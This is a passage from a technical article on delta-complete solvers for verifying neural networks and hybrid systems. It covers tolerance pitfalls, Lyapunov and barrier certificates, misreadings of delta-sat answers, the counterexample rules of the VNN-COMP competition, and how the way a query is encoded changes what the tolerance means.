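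Their remedy uses three tolerances, δ′ < ε < δ. The procedure searches with tolerance δ′ for states that miss the requirement by at least ε. Because δ′ is smaller than ε, every counterexample it finds is real. If it finds none, any violation is smaller than ε, and therefore smaller than δ. In their experiments, ε was 0.99δ and δ′ was 0.98δ.

They first tried the procedure on 24 standard minimization problems, with δ = 0.0001. Their faster variant found a value within 0.0001 of the known minimum in 22 of them. In the other two, its value was about 0.0004 and 0.0006 too high. Errors this small rarely matter in optimization, but a safety requirement may not allow them.

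They also searched for Lyapunov functions, the standard tool for proving that a system returns to its equilibrium from nearby states. A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that is zero at the equilibrium, is positive everywhere else, and always falls as the system moves, much as a swinging pendulum loses energy to friction.

For a damped pendulum with angle x₁ and angular velocity x₂, the solver took 44 seconds to find V = 35.7x₁² + 40.7x₁x₂ + 84.4x₂² (coefficients rounded). The formula required 50V to exceed 0.5 and to fall at a rate of more than 0.5 for states between 0.1 and 1 from the equilibrium. Since δ was 0.05, delta-sat still proves that 50V exceeds 0.45 and falls at a rate of more than 0.45, so V is positive and decreasing there.

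But the tolerance also shrinks the region the result covers. The formula excludes states with x₁² + x₂² up to 0.01, and the weakened formula excludes them up to 0.06. The result therefore holds only at distances from the origin between about 0.245 and 0.975.

The second system, the damped Mathieu system, behaves like a spring whose stiffness, 2 + sin t, varies with time. Unlike the first formula, this one contained no margin, so a function that rises slowly could have passed with the same δ. The solver returned V = 90.3x₁² + 54.7x₁x₂ + 50.5x₂².

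To check such a candidate, the engineer can fix its parameters and run a new query for states that violate the original requirement. An unsat result then proves, without any tolerance, that the candidate meets the requirement. For the Mathieu function, algebra is enough. With these coefficients, the rate of change of V is a quadratic expression in x₁ and x₂ that is negative at every state except the equilibrium for all times from 0.1 to 1, the range the formula covered. If the new query does not return unsat, the engineer can repeat the search with a required margin larger than δ, as in the pendulum example.

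### Queries loosened to silence an alarm

Suppose the toy network must keep its output above 1.08 but falls short by about 0.0042. The solver returns delta-sat for the query m(x) ≤ 0. An engineer who takes this for a numerical problem might change the query to m(x) ≤ −0.01. A delta-complete solver with δ = 0.001 must now return unsat, because m(x) never comes within 0.001 of the new threshold. The answer is correct, but it proves only that every output is above 1.07.

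This loosening has the opposite effect of the delta-weakening, which can only add false alarms. A query of m(x) ≤ −τ makes the violation formula harder to satisfy, so it can exclude real violations. The resulting certificate looks the same as any other, so it misleads a reviewer who sees only "unsat". The reviewer can catch the change by comparing the solver's input file with the written requirement, or by evaluating the original property at the counterexamples from earlier runs. The engineer may have a good reason to accept 1.07, but then the requirement should state 1.07.

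*Neural Lyapunov Control*, by Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), introduced an influential method for designing controllers. A learner trains a controller together with a neural network that serves as the Lyapunov function V. dReal then searches for a state that breaks the Lyapunov conditions, and the learner adds that state to its training data. The cycle ends when dReal returns unsat. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) wrongly describes the algorithm as ending when dReal accepts the formula as "fully satisfied". The formula describes a violation, so a programmer who followed the survey would stop at the first counterexample and call the controller stable.

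For two of their problems, a hovering ducted fan and a jointed robot that must balance, Chang and colleagues "numerically relaxed the conditions slightly" after training had converged, because dReal had numerical difficulties. They refer readers to the project's website for the effect. The size of the relaxation matters because if the relaxed condition lets V rise by up to κ per second, a system that starts at V = 0.5 could reach the edge of the region V ≤ 1 after 0.5/κ seconds. With κ = 0.001 that is a little over eight minutes, whereas a true Lyapunov function would keep the system inside forever.

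### Regions left out of the query

A delta-complete solver may be unable to verify even a valid Lyapunov function. Both V and its rate of change are zero at the equilibrium, so the margin by which the conditions hold shrinks to zero near it. As with the cart's proof step, the solver may return delta-sat however small δ is.

Chang and colleagues avoid this by requiring in the query that the sum of the squares of the state variables be at least ε, which excludes a ball of radius √ε around the origin from the search. They argue that states inside it "correspond to disturbances that are physically insignificant". For the final check of their inverted pendulum, ε was 0.04, which gives a radius of 0.2. If the angle is in radians, as is usual, the ball includes a pendulum leaning 11 degrees from vertical. By their own definition, √ε should be far smaller than the region being verified, but for a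 robot with two links √ε was 0.1 and the region's radius was 0.5.

The solver has proved nothing inside the ball, where the system may circle the equilibrium or settle near it. A trained network's lowest point will almost never be exactly at the equilibrium, so the learned V probably breaks the Lyapunov conditions somewhere in the ball. Any state where it does is a real counterexample to the certificate, though the system is not necessarily unstable. Chang and colleagues nevertheless call the resulting system "provably stable", and a reader who takes this in the textbook sense will believe that it returns all the way to its equilibrium.

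Excluding a range of times can hide a failure in the same way. The query for the Mathieu system covered only times from 0.1 to 1. At t = π/2, when the spring is stiffest, the function V that the solver found rises at a rate of about 0.87 in the state x₁ = 0.4, x₂ = −0.76. The system may well be stable, but this function cannot prove it, because a stability claim covers all times. A reader can write down the set of states and times that the query covers, then check whether the conditions hold outside it.

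Sometimes a separate argument can cover the region near the equilibrium that the solver's result leaves out. The only nonlinear term in the pendulum's equations is sin x₁, which differs from x₁ by at most |x₁|³/6. The rate of change of the pendulum's V at distance r from the equilibrium is therefore at most −2.67r² + 29r⁴, which is negative for r between 0 and 0.3. The solver's result starts at r = 0.245, so the two results overlap and together prove that the pendulum returns to its equilibrium from nearby states.

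### Writing the exclusion into the claim

Where no such argument is available, one can weaken the claim. A system is stable in the ordinary sense if, for every distance r > 0, motions that start close enough to the equilibrium stay within r of it. A weaker property, ε-stability, requires this only for r ≥ ε, where ε is a distance and not its square. It explicitly allows any behavior within ε of the equilibrium.

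An ε-Lyapunov function V proves this property using two nested balls, the outer one of radius ε. V must be lower everywhere inside the inner ball than anywhere outside the outer ball, by some margin, and it must fall at some minimum rate outside the inner ball. A motion that starts in the inner ball then cannot leave the outer ball, because V would have to rise on the way out.

The pendulum's V meets these conditions with radii 0.1 and 0.2. It is at most 0.92 inside the inner ball and at least 1.13 outside the outer ball, and between radii 0.1 and 0.975 it falls at a rate of at least 0.009. Each inequality holds with a margin, so a delta-complete solver must confirm all of them once δ is small enough. The query of Chang and colleagues does not compare V on two balls, so an unsat result does not show that a motion stays close to the equilibrium after entering the excluded ball.

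*Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) defines its own version of ε-stability for controllers that act in steps. It proves that, for small enough ε, verifying this property and an invariant set (one the system never leaves) guarantees that the system comes as close to the equilibrium as desired. After stating the caveats, the paper calls the verified set a region of attraction "for simplicity". A reader who sees that term in a summary can't tell from it that there is an exception for a small ball around the equilibrium.

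This problem largely remains in more recent work. *Two‑Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports verification up to 10,000 times faster than dReal on continuous systems, but the margin at the equilibrium is still zero if the verifier checks the textbook conditions. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses dReal to certify a neural controller that holds an iron ball at a set height, but only for one stated set of states. A numerical calculation suggests that V falls over a larger region, which the certificate does not cover.

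Safety proofs have a similar difficulty and a similar remedy. A barrier function B is negative on the safe side of a boundary and zero on the boundary. The usual rule requires the system to start where B ≤ 0 and B to be falling whenever it equals zero. This leaves no room for error between a state on the boundary and an unsafe state just beyond it.

One robust version, an ε-barrier, moves the boundary inward. The system must start where B ≤ −ε, and B must fall at some minimum rate wherever it equals −ε. A second version lets the system cross B = −ε for a limited time, provided that B stays below a fixed negative number during that time and every state is back where B < −ε at the end.

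The second version fixes the earlier example, in which the cart must stay between −2 and 2 and the proof step had no margin. Assume that each round lasts exactly half a second, and let the cart start a round anywhere from −1.6 to 1.6. It stays within 1.6 of zero during the round and ends within 1.5. The engineer can therefore use the solver to check that the cart stays within 1.7 throughout and ends within 1.55. Both conditions hold by at least 0.05, so a solver with δ = 0.001 can return unsat.

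Platzer and Qian handle loops differently. An engineer must first find a loop invariant, a condition that stays true after every round. If each round is also robustly safe in their sense, differential dynamic logic can prove safety for all rounds without an excluded region.

### Delta-sat dismissed as noise

A user can also ignore a delta-sat that reflects a real violation. Near an equilibrium, delta-sat often comes from a vanishing margin, so someone who has seen this many times may start to treat every delta-sat as a product of the tolerance. This habit misleads the user first, and then anyone who reads the resulting statement that verification "found no confirmed violation".

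This habit often comes from the mistaken idea that a violation reported at δ = 0.001 can be no larger than 0.001. Delta-sat only shows that m* is at most δ, with no lower limit. If the toy network had to keep its output above 2, the minimum margin would be about −0.92, and the solver would return delta-sat, just as it would for a network that is safe by 0.0003.

The solution that the solver prints can also mislead the user, because the solver stops at the first box it cannot rule out and does not look for the worst one. If the output must be at least 2, the solver might print a small box around (0.5005, 0.5, 0.5), where the output is 2.0005. A user who evaluated the network there would find no violation, although the output at (0, 1, 0) is only 1.0758. Checking the printed point can confirm a violation but cannot rule one out, so a user who finds none there needs a smaller δ or a wider search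 to settle the question.

Chang and colleagues treat delta-sat more cautiously during training. They add every state that dReal returns to the training data, whether or not it really breaks the conditions. A spurious state uses some computing time, but the cycle still cannot end until dReal returns unsat.

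## What a delta-sat answer does and does not establish

In a training loop, a spurious state only wastes computing time. In a safety case, someone has to decide whether the system can misbehave, and delta-sat does not settle that. When a delta-complete solver returns delta-sat for the violation query m(x) ≤ 0, it has shown only that the minimum margin m* is at most δ. The output does not distinguish a real violation, where m* ≤ 0 and some allowed input breaks the property, from a false alarm, where m* lies in the undetermined band and the property holds.

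### Three misreadings

An engineer who reads delta-sat as "unsafe" may report a violation in a network that has none. The "δ-unsafe" label that dReach prints makes this mistake easy. Gao and colleagues argued that a system in the band can hardly count as safe in practice, but that is a judgment about how much margin the system should have. A delta-sat answer doesn't identify any input on which the system fails.

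Reading delta-sat as "safe up to δ" is worse, because it reverses the bound. "Safe up to δ" should mean that no input falls short of the requirement by δ or more, so m* > −δ. Delta-sat sets no lower limit on m*, as the toy network that fell short by 0.92 showed. To claim "safe up to δ", an engineer has to get unsat on a different query, m(x) ≤ −δ.

The third misreading is to count delta-sat answers as solved cases in tables of results. Suppose a tool returns unsat for 70 of 100 properties and delta-sat for the other 30, and its developers report 100 solved cases. They have proved 70 properties and left 30 open. Counting this way also rewards a large tolerance. The three versions of the toy network in the earlier table had minimum margins of −0.0042, 0.0003 and 0.0058. With δ = 0.01, a program that always returned delta-sat would be correct on all three. A fair table would list proofs, confirmed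 violations and open cases separately, and state δ.

### Checking the returned point

The quickest way to settle a delta-sat answer is to evaluate the network at an input the solver found. The solver prints a small box with a range for every variable. The engineer picks one input x from the box and computes m(x) afresh, ignoring the solver's values for everything the network computes from x.

The computation needs a validated error bound. Interval arithmetic with outward rounding provides one by returning a range guaranteed to contain the true m(x). If the upper end of the range is zero or less, x is a proven counterexample to the property. If the lower end is above zero, the network behaves correctly at x. Otherwise, the engineer repeats the calculation with more digits, which eventually gives a clear answer unless m(x) is exactly zero. For a ReLU network, even that case can be settled,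 because the weights in the file are fractions and a program that calculates with exact fractions can compute m(x) without error.

The engineer should check the input conditions just as strictly. The delta-weakening does not change the bounds on variables, but it loosens any input condition that the formula states as an atom, such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. The returned point may then exceed that limit by up to δ, and a failure outside the allowed inputs does not violate the property.

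If m(x) is positive, other inputs may still break the property. The engineer can search nearby for a lower value, for example by repeatedly moving x a small step in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. A search that finds no violation is weak evidence of safety, because some violations are hard to find this way. SoundnessBench, a set of test problems for neural network verifiers, includes deliberately hidden counterexamples that such searches tend to miss. In the 2026 annual verification competition, the tool α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of the benchmark's 60 problems, NeuralSAT for 13 and PyRAT for 7.

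### Running again with a smaller tolerance

If the check finds no violation, the engineer can rerun the solver with a smaller δ. If m* is positive, the solver must return unsat once δ is below m*, which proves the property. If m* is negative, the solver returns delta-sat at every δ, but these repeated answers don't prove a violation, because each returned point may have a tiny positive margin.

A second query fixes this. It is the trick from the section on existence claims, where asking for more than necessary absorbed the tolerance. At each δ, the engineer also asks whether m(x) ≤ −δ. If the solver returns delta-sat to this, some input satisfies m(x) ≤ 0, and the violation is real even if nobody has computed the margin at any point. Taken together, the two queries give these outcomes:

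| Answer to m(x) ≤ 0 | Answer to m(x) ≤ −δ | What this proves |
|---|---|---|
| unsat | not needed | m* > 0, so the property holds |
| delta-sat | delta-sat | m* ≤ 0, so an input breaks the property |
| delta-sat | unsat | −δ < m* ≤ δ, so the question is still open |

For a violation with several conditions, the engineer shifts every inequality in the same way.

Suppose the toy network's output must stay above 1.07537. Its lowest output is about 1.07577, so m* is about 0.0004. With δ = 0.001, delta-sat and unsat are both correct answers to m(x) ≤ 0. As before, the grid procedure can return delta-sat because of the corner (0, 1, 0). Interval arithmetic then puts the margin at that corner between 0.00039 and 0.00040, so the corner is not a violation. But the engineer does not know that the corner is the worst input, and so has learned nothing about the rest of the cube. The query m(x) ≤ −0.001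 must return unsat, because even its weakened form, m(x) ≤ 0, has no solution. That answer rules out only margins of −0.001 or lower, so the engineer still does not know whether the requirement holds.

With δ = 0.0001, the weakened query is m(x) ≤ 0.0001, which no input satisfies. The solver must return unsat, which gives the engineer an exact proof that the output stays above 1.07537 and shows that the delta-sat answer at δ = 0.001 was a false alarm.

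Raising the required level to 1.07617 makes m* about −0.0004. At δ = 0.001, the solver must return delta-sat for m(x) ≤ 0 but may return either delta-sat or unsat for m(x) ≤ −0.001. At δ = 0.0001, the query m(x) ≤ −0.0001 has a solution, so the solver must return delta-sat, which proves a violation.

In general, the procedure ends at the latest when δ falls below the absolute value of m*. If m* is exactly zero, it may never end. The solver then returns delta-sat for m(x) ≤ 0 at every δ and may always return unsat for m(x) ≤ −δ, so the engineer learns only that m* is within δ of zero. A zero margin occurs, for example, when a ReLU neuron's output must stay above 0 but reaches 0 for some input. An exact solver can decide such a case for a ReLU network, but there may be no general method for a sigmoid network.

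The procedure may therefore run forever on cases that are not robust, as may the algorithms for the quasi-decidable problems that Ratschan studied with Franek and Zgliczynski. For a single inequality, those are exactly the cases with m* = 0. A user cannot tell in advance whether a problem is one of them, so a run that has lasted a week may be about to finish or may never finish.

Computing time usually becomes a limit sooner. If the functions in the formula have bounded slope, making δ ten times smaller means the grid procedure needs a grid ten times finer in each direction. With three inputs, that is 1,000 times as many points. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, a much-studied set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, it is 100,000 times as many. Interval pruning usually does far better because it can discard large boxes at once, but it slows down where the margin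 is close to zero, which is where a smaller δ matters. If the solver runs out of time, the engineer can still report the last completed pair of answers, such as "−0.0005 < m* ≤ 0.0005".

### Proving that an exact solution exists

Shifting a query by δ works for inequalities but not for equations, which have no stricter version. The solution to an equation may also be impossible to write out in full as a decimal. Suppose that a mechanism comes to rest at a position x where cos x = x, and that resting beyond 0.7 is unsafe. A solver returns delta-sat with x = 0.7391. Evaluating cos x − x there gives a small nonzero number, and no other finite decimal would give exactly zero either.

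It is still possible to prove that the mechanism has an unsafe resting point. The function cos x − x is continuous, and it is about 0.0001 at x = 0.7390 and about −0.0002 at x = 0.7392, so it must be exactly zero somewhere in between. Every position in between is beyond 0.7, so this resting point is unsafe.

The topological degree extends this test to n equations in n variables. For two equations, f(x, y) = 0 and g(x, y) = 0, the values of f and g at each point are the components of an arrow. As a point travels once around the edge of a region, the arrow turns, and the degree is the number of full turns it makes, counted with a sign for direction. If the degree is not zero, the region contains an exact solution. A computer can find the degree from approximate values, provided that f and g are never both zero at the same point on the edge.

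The test confirms only solutions that survive small changes to the equations. The equation (x − 0.8)² = 0 has the solution 0.8, but the test cannot confirm it, because the left side is positive both above and below 0.8 and the degree is therefore zero. The degree is also zero for (x − 0.8)² + 0.0001 = 0, which has no solution. A solver with δ = 0.001 may still correctly return delta-sat for this second equation, since its left side is only 0.0001 at x = 0.8.

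Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski proved their result for systems with as many equations as variables. Their algorithm splits the region into ever smaller boxes, discards those that interval arithmetic shows have no solution, and uses the degree to confirm that a solution exists. When a formula has more variables than equations, an engineer can fix the extra ones at the values the solver returned and test the rest. If the test succeeds, an exact solution exists. If it fails, other fixed values might still work.

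Other solvers are designed to give exact answers. Alessandro Cimatti, Alberto Griggio, Ahmed Irfan, Marco Roveri and Roberto Sebastiani developed incremental linearization, in which the solver replaces each nonlinear term with a new variable, such as e^x with z, and solves the resulting linear formula. If that formula is unsatisfiable, so is the original, and this result doesn't depend on a tolerance. If the linear solver returns x = 1 and z = 2, the solution is wrong because e is about 2.718. The solver then adds a true linear constraint that rules it out, such as z ≥ 2.718x for x between 0 and 2, and tries again.

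To confirm a solution, the solver checks whether the formula holds for every value the nonlinear terms could take within computed bounds. This works well for inequalities with some slack but badly for equations. Cimatti, Griggio and Sebastiani, with Enrico Lipparini, later addressed the problem with equations by using numerical minimization to propose candidate solutions and the topological degree test to check a small box around each candidate for a solution.

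The ksmt calculus, by Franz Brauße, Konstantin Korovin, Margarita Korovina and Norbert Müller, also combines linear reasoning with numerical approximation. It builds a trial assignment and, when a nonlinear constraint fails there, adds a linear constraint that excludes that assignment and the points around it. If the constraints clearly hold at the trial assignment, it has found an exact solution. Its developers proved that it can also be used as a delta-complete procedure for formulas with bounded variables. An exact solver of this kind may not finish on the borderline problems for which a delta-complete solver returns delta-sat.

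For a single network with a box of allowed inputs, an engineer rarely needs any of this, because every other quantity follows from the input and evaluating the network at a point is enough to confirm a violation. Equations that can't be solved step by step arise more often when a formula includes the physics around the network, such as the resting position of a machine or the balance of currents in a power grid.

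### How a competition dealt with near-miss counterexamples

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has had to decide what counts as a counterexample. Most of its entrants are not delta-complete solvers, and they answer "sat" or "unsat" without qualification. But a counterexample that passes only if the judges allow a small error, like a delta-sat answer, shows only that the constraints can be satisfied to within a tolerance.

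Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organizers run all the tools. A tool gets 10 points for a correct sat or unsat answer, nothing for a timeout or "unknown", and −150 for an incorrect answer. The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, a tool that answers sat, meaning it found a violation, must provide a valid counterexample for its answer to count as correct. An unsat answer, meaning no violation exists, needs no evidence and counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

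What counts as a valid counterexample therefore matters. Tools were supposed to submit both the input and the network's output for each counterexample. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that some outputs were missing and others differed from those of ONNX Runtime, which the organizers use to run the networks. The rules did not clearly cover these cases. The organizers discarded the submitted outputs and recomputed them from the inputs, and they published an alternative ranking that penalized missing or wrong outputs. Recomputing from the input is the point check described above, though without an error bound.

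A year later, recomputing the output also proved insufficient. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that, because of rounding, the same input could break a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, which the organizers had not noticed in earlier years. They published two full sets of results, one accepting a counterexample only if the recomputed output broke the property exactly, and the other allowing an error of 10⁻⁶. Wu explained the decision to participants before publication in a November 2025 email, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*.

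The choice made a large difference for some tools. The table gives the counts for the main set of 16 benchmarks, each a group of related problems.

| Tool | Unsat answers credited, exact rule | Unsat answers credited, 10⁻⁶ allowed | Incorrect results, exact rule | Incorrect results, 10⁻⁶ allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,493 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,370 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,072 | 0 | 2 |
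| CORA | 926 | 908 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 810 | 810 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 728 | 0 | 19 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 740 | 55 | 437 |

The total number of incorrect results rose from 62 to 495. For every tool, the rise matches the drop in credited unsat answers, and the number of credited sat answers did not change. The tolerance therefore affected the results only by allowing near-miss counterexamples to overturn other tools' unsat answers.

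SobolBox accounts for 382 of the 433 additional incorrect results. It samples inputs and searches for the extremes of the output, and its developer describes its unsat answers as "high-confidence but unsound", so many of them may have been wrong. The other 51 came from NeuralSAT, CORA, NNV and PyRAT, and it is impossible to tell from the counts how many of those answers were wrong. If a network satisfies its property with a minimum margin of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tool can correctly prove that the property holds. But under the tolerant rule, another tool can submit an input with that margin as a valid counterexample, and the first tool then loses 150 points.

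The rankings barely changed. α,β-CROWN won either way, and NNV fell from fifth to sixth, behind nnenum. Kaulen and colleagues did not settle the rule for future years, but suggested that researchers look for counterexamples that remain valid on different hardware.

### The 2026 rule and what it leaves open

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* why the old tolerance was unsatisfactory. A property that holds as written may fail once its constraints are loosened, so one tool could prove the original property while another returned a counterexample to the loosened one, and both answers could in principle count as correct. A delta-complete solver allows this overlap by design, and the name "delta-sat" signals it to the user. In the competition, however, both answers were about the same unmodified property,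 so at most one could be right.

Under the new rule, the submitted input must meet the input conditions exactly. This closes a gap that a small tolerance can hide. If a network's output changes 1,000 times as fast as its input, an input that is 10⁻⁶ outside the allowed range can shift the output by 10⁻³. The organizers then run the network on that input with fixed versions of ONNX Runtime and the related software, on a CPU, and compare the result with the original output conditions. There are two ways to pass:

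- CORRECT: the recomputed output meets the conditions for a violation exactly. The counterexample establishes that the property fails, and tools that answered unsat incur the penalty.
- CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE: the recomputed output misses those conditions by no more than 10⁻⁴. The tool that submitted the counterexample avoids the penalty for an incorrect answer, but other tools' unsat answers stand.

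The new tolerance is 100 times wider than the one from 2025, but a near miss can no longer cause another tool to lose points. Ladner and colleagues are less clear about how the near miss itself is scored. They write both that only exact counterexamples receive the regular score for a sat answer and that results within the tolerance received full points.

Near misses appear to have earned full points in the published scores. α,β-CROWN answered all 50 problems in a set about adaptive cruise control, 34 unsat and 16 sat, and received 500 points. Vibecheck and PyRAT each answered 32 unsat and 17 sat, and each received 490 points. Each of these two tools must therefore have answered sat on at least one problem where α,β-CROWN answered unsat, yet none of the three received a penalty. α,β-CROWN would have lost 150 points if a counterexample to one of its unsat answers had been exact, so each disputed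 counterexample presumably passed only within the tolerance.

At least one pair of contradictory answers therefore still both earned full marks. The tables for each benchmark list the properties each tool verified and falsified, without separating exact counterexamples from near misses, so the total of the "falsified" column may include both violations and false alarms. For example, if the toy network's output had to stay above 1.0757, the property would hold with a minimum margin of about 0.00007. A tool that submitted the corner (0, 1, 0) as a counterexample would be within the tolerance and get credit for falsifying a true property.

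The new rule is a reasonable way to run a contest, because it keeps a tool from losing 150 points over a rounding difference in either direction. It is less satisfactory as a record of evidence, since it gives the same credit to a violation and to a near miss. The organizers already store this distinction, and publishing it as a separate column would fix the problem.

Ladner and colleagues say that the rule does not remove the difficulty. The recomputed output is itself rounded, while many verification methods reason about exact real numbers. A counterexample very close to the limit may still be classified differently depending on how the software evaluates the network. Using the same software versions makes the verdict repeatable, but it does not provide "an implementation-independent notion of validity". Evaluating the network with interval arithmetic would provide one for the network as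 a mathematical function, though the result could disagree with what the deployed software computes.

By contrast, the judges do not check unsat answers at all. Under the exact rule of 2025, SobolBox received credit for 1,122 unsat answers that its developer does not regard as proofs. Kaulen and colleagues, and Ladner and colleagues a year later, said that requiring tools to submit proofs for their unsat answers was a longer-term goal.

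## How the encoding changes what the tolerance means

The undetermined band runs from 0 to δ only if the violation query is a single atom, m(x) ≤ 0, with the whole network inside m as one expression. An engineer can encode the same query in other ways, for example by multiplying an inequality by a constant, changing units, comparing logarithms instead of probabilities, or giving each neuron its own variable. These encodings can have the same solutions but different delta-weakenings, because the tolerance loosens each atom as written.

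In their paper on dReach, Gao and colleagues call the perturbation "purely syntactic", meaning that it changes a system's description, not its motions. They prove that the weakened description allows every motion the original allows. How many more it allows depends on how the description is written.

### Rescaling an atom

The inequalities f ≤ 0 and 1000·f ≤ 0 have the same solutions, but a tolerance of δ loosens the first to f ≤ δ and the second to f ≤ δ/1000. Dividing by 1000 instead gives f/1000 ≤ 0, which loosens to f ≤ 1000δ.

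Rescaling a constraint can change which answers are correct. When the toy network's output must stay above 1.0755, the minimum of the margin m(x) is about 0.0003, so a delta-complete solver with δ = 0.001 may return either unsat or delta-sat for m(x) ≤ 0. If the engineer writes 1000·m(x) ≤ 0 instead, the solver must return unsat. When the output must stay above 1.07, the minimum margin is about 0.0058, and the solver must return unsat for m(x) ≤ 0. If the engineer writes m(x)/100 ≤ 0 instead, delta-sat is also correct, because the weakened query allows margins up to 0.1.

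A tolerance of 0.000001 on m(x)/1000 is no stricter than a tolerance of 0.001 on m(x), so someone who reads "δ = 0.001" in a verification result cannot tell how strict the check was without seeing the formula.

Changing units also rescales the constraints. Gao and colleagues model a bouncing ball with height x and velocity v. When the ball hits the floor, the model requires x = 0, sets the new velocity to αv for some constant α, and sets the new height to the old height. The weakening lets each of the three equations be off by δ, so the same number serves as a tolerance on both height and velocity. If the model uses meters, δ = 0.001 lets the ball bounce while still a millimeter above the floor, but if it uses millimeters, the same δ allows only a thousandth of a millimeter.

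Other rewritings distort the tolerance unevenly. The equations h = 0 and h² = 0 have the same solution, but at δ = 0.001 the first allows h to be as large as 0.001 and the second allows about 0.032. The pendulum formula of Kong and colleagues, with δ = 0.05, compared squared distances with its limits. If it had compared the distances themselves, the result would have held for distances from 0.15 to 0.95 instead of from about 0.245 to 0.975, covering more near the equilibrium and slightly less at the outer edge.

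### Probabilities and logits

Suppose a network ends in a sigmoid whose output p is the probability that some system produces a harmful output. The requirement is that p stay below 0.0001 for every allowed input, so the violation query is p ≥ 0.0001. At δ = 0.001, the weakened query is p ≥ −0.0009. A sigmoid's output is always positive, so every network satisfies the weakened query, and delta-sat is a correct answer even if the network meets the original requirement.

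Interval pruning could still return unsat if the range it computes for p lies entirely below 0.0001. But delta-completeness does not require a solver to return unsat here, even if p never exceeds one in a billion.

The engineer can avoid this by writing the query in terms of the logit z, the input to the sigmoid. Since p = σ(z), z = ln(p/(1 − p)), so p ≥ 0.0001 means z ≥ −9.2102. With δ = 0.001, the threshold drops to −9.2112, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.0000999. The tolerance moves the probability threshold by only about 10⁻⁷.

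A shift of δ in the logit multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by e^δ, which is about 1.001 here. For any small probability threshold, the tolerance is therefore about 0.1 percent of the threshold. If the threshold were 0.5, the choice of encoding would matter much less, because the tolerance would move the threshold by 0.001 in the probability encoding and by 0.00025 in the logit encoding. Rescaling the constraint also fixes the example, since the tolerance loosens 10,000·p ≥ 1 only to p ≥ 0.0000999.

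The logit encoding also removes the last sigmoid from the formula. If all the other neurons are ReLUs, only linear arithmetic remains, and an exact solver can answer the query without a tolerance. In the toy network, 4σ(f₁ − f₂) ≤ 1.0755 becomes roughly f₁ − f₂ ≤ −1.0003. The difference f₁ − f₂ is never below −1, so no input satisfies this inequality.

The engineer has to round the new constant in the right direction. The exact logit threshold for 0.0001 is −9.21024 to five decimals. Rounding it down to −9.2103 makes the violation query slightly easier to satisfy, so an unsat answer still proves the original property. Rounding it up to −9.21 would exclude from the query inputs with probabilities between 0.0001 and about 0.00010002, which break the requirement, so an unsat answer would not rule them out.

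Classifiers raise the same issue. They usually turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. This keeps the labels in the same order but changes the size of the gaps between them. If two labels each have a probability of about 0.01 and their scores differ by 0.01, their probabilities differ by only about 0.0001. At δ = 0.001, the difference in probabilities falls inside the undetermined band, but the difference in scores does not.

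### When a small change to the text is a small change to the system

These encodings differ at a fixed δ, but they may all agree once δ is small enough. In *Relating Syntactic and Semantic Perturbations of Hybrid Automata*, Roohi, Prabhakar and Viswanathan (2018) worked out when this happens. They loosened every condition in the description of a hybrid system by δ and compared the behavior of the original and loosened systems.

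In one counterexample, two clocks, x and y, start at 0 and run at the same speed. The system may enter a certain mode only when x < 2 and y > 2, which never happens because the clocks always agree. Loosening the conditions by δ gives x < 2 + δ and y > 2 − δ. Both hold when the clocks read 2, so the mode becomes reachable for every positive δ.

If the constraints were x ≤ 2 and y ≥ 2 instead of strict inequalities, the system could enter the mode when both clocks equal 2, even without any tolerance. Whether the exact system is safe therefore depends on the choice between < and ≤, but a delta-complete solver may return delta-sat either way.

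Roohi and colleagues proved that, for formulas with only non-strict inequalities, continuous functions and bounded variables, a small enough δ keeps every solution of the weakened formula within any chosen distance ε of a solution of the original. If the original has no solution, the weakened formula also has none once δ is small enough, so rerunning the solver with ever smaller δ eventually gives unsat. They note that earlier results of this kind, including Ratschan's, measured the difference between two sets of solutions by volume. A single point has no volume, so two sets can count as equal by that measure even though only one contains a violation.

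This theorem covers every encoding that meets its conditions, so equivalent encodings of a safe system must all yield unsat once δ is small enough. But one may do so at δ = 0.01 and another only at δ = 10⁻⁹.

For a hybrid system, the theorem also requires a limit on the number of mode changes, as another counterexample shows. A system alternates between two modes, and it can enter a forbidden third mode only if a visit to the first has lasted at least two units of time. The conditions on its clocks limit each visit to one unit. When Roohi and colleagues loosened two of these conditions by δ, the nth visit could last 1 + nδ units. With δ = 0.001, the forbidden mode becomes reachable after about a thousand visits. A smaller δ only delays this, so no positive δ keeps the system safe for an unlimited number of visits.

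The proof shows that a suitable δ exists but gives no formula for it, and Roohi and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can always compute a δ for a desired ε. For a feedforward neural network, whose layers each run once, simple arithmetic gives a usable bound.

### One equation per neuron

If each neuron has its own variable and equation, the weakening lets every neuron's value be off by up to δ, and later layers can magnify the errors from earlier ones.

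Suppose layer k computes z_k = φ(W_k z_{k−1} + b_k), where z_{k−1} is the list of outputs from the previous layer, W_k is a matrix of weights, b_k is a list of constants and φ is the activation function. Three quantities determine how errors grow:

- L is the Lipschitz constant of φ, its steepest slope, which is 1 for ReLU and 1/4 for the sigmoid.
- ‖W_k‖ is the largest absolute row sum of W_k. To find it, add up the absolute values of the weights going into each neuron and take the largest total.
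- e_k is the largest amount by which a neuron's value in layer k can differ, in a solution of the weakened formula, from what the network really computes for the same input.

The errors then satisfy

e_k ≤ δ + L‖W_k‖e_{k−1}, with e_0 = 0.

The first term is the tolerance on the layer's own equations. The second is the error from the previous layer, which the weights multiply by at most ‖W_k‖ and the activation by at most L. The starting error is zero because both calculations use the same input.

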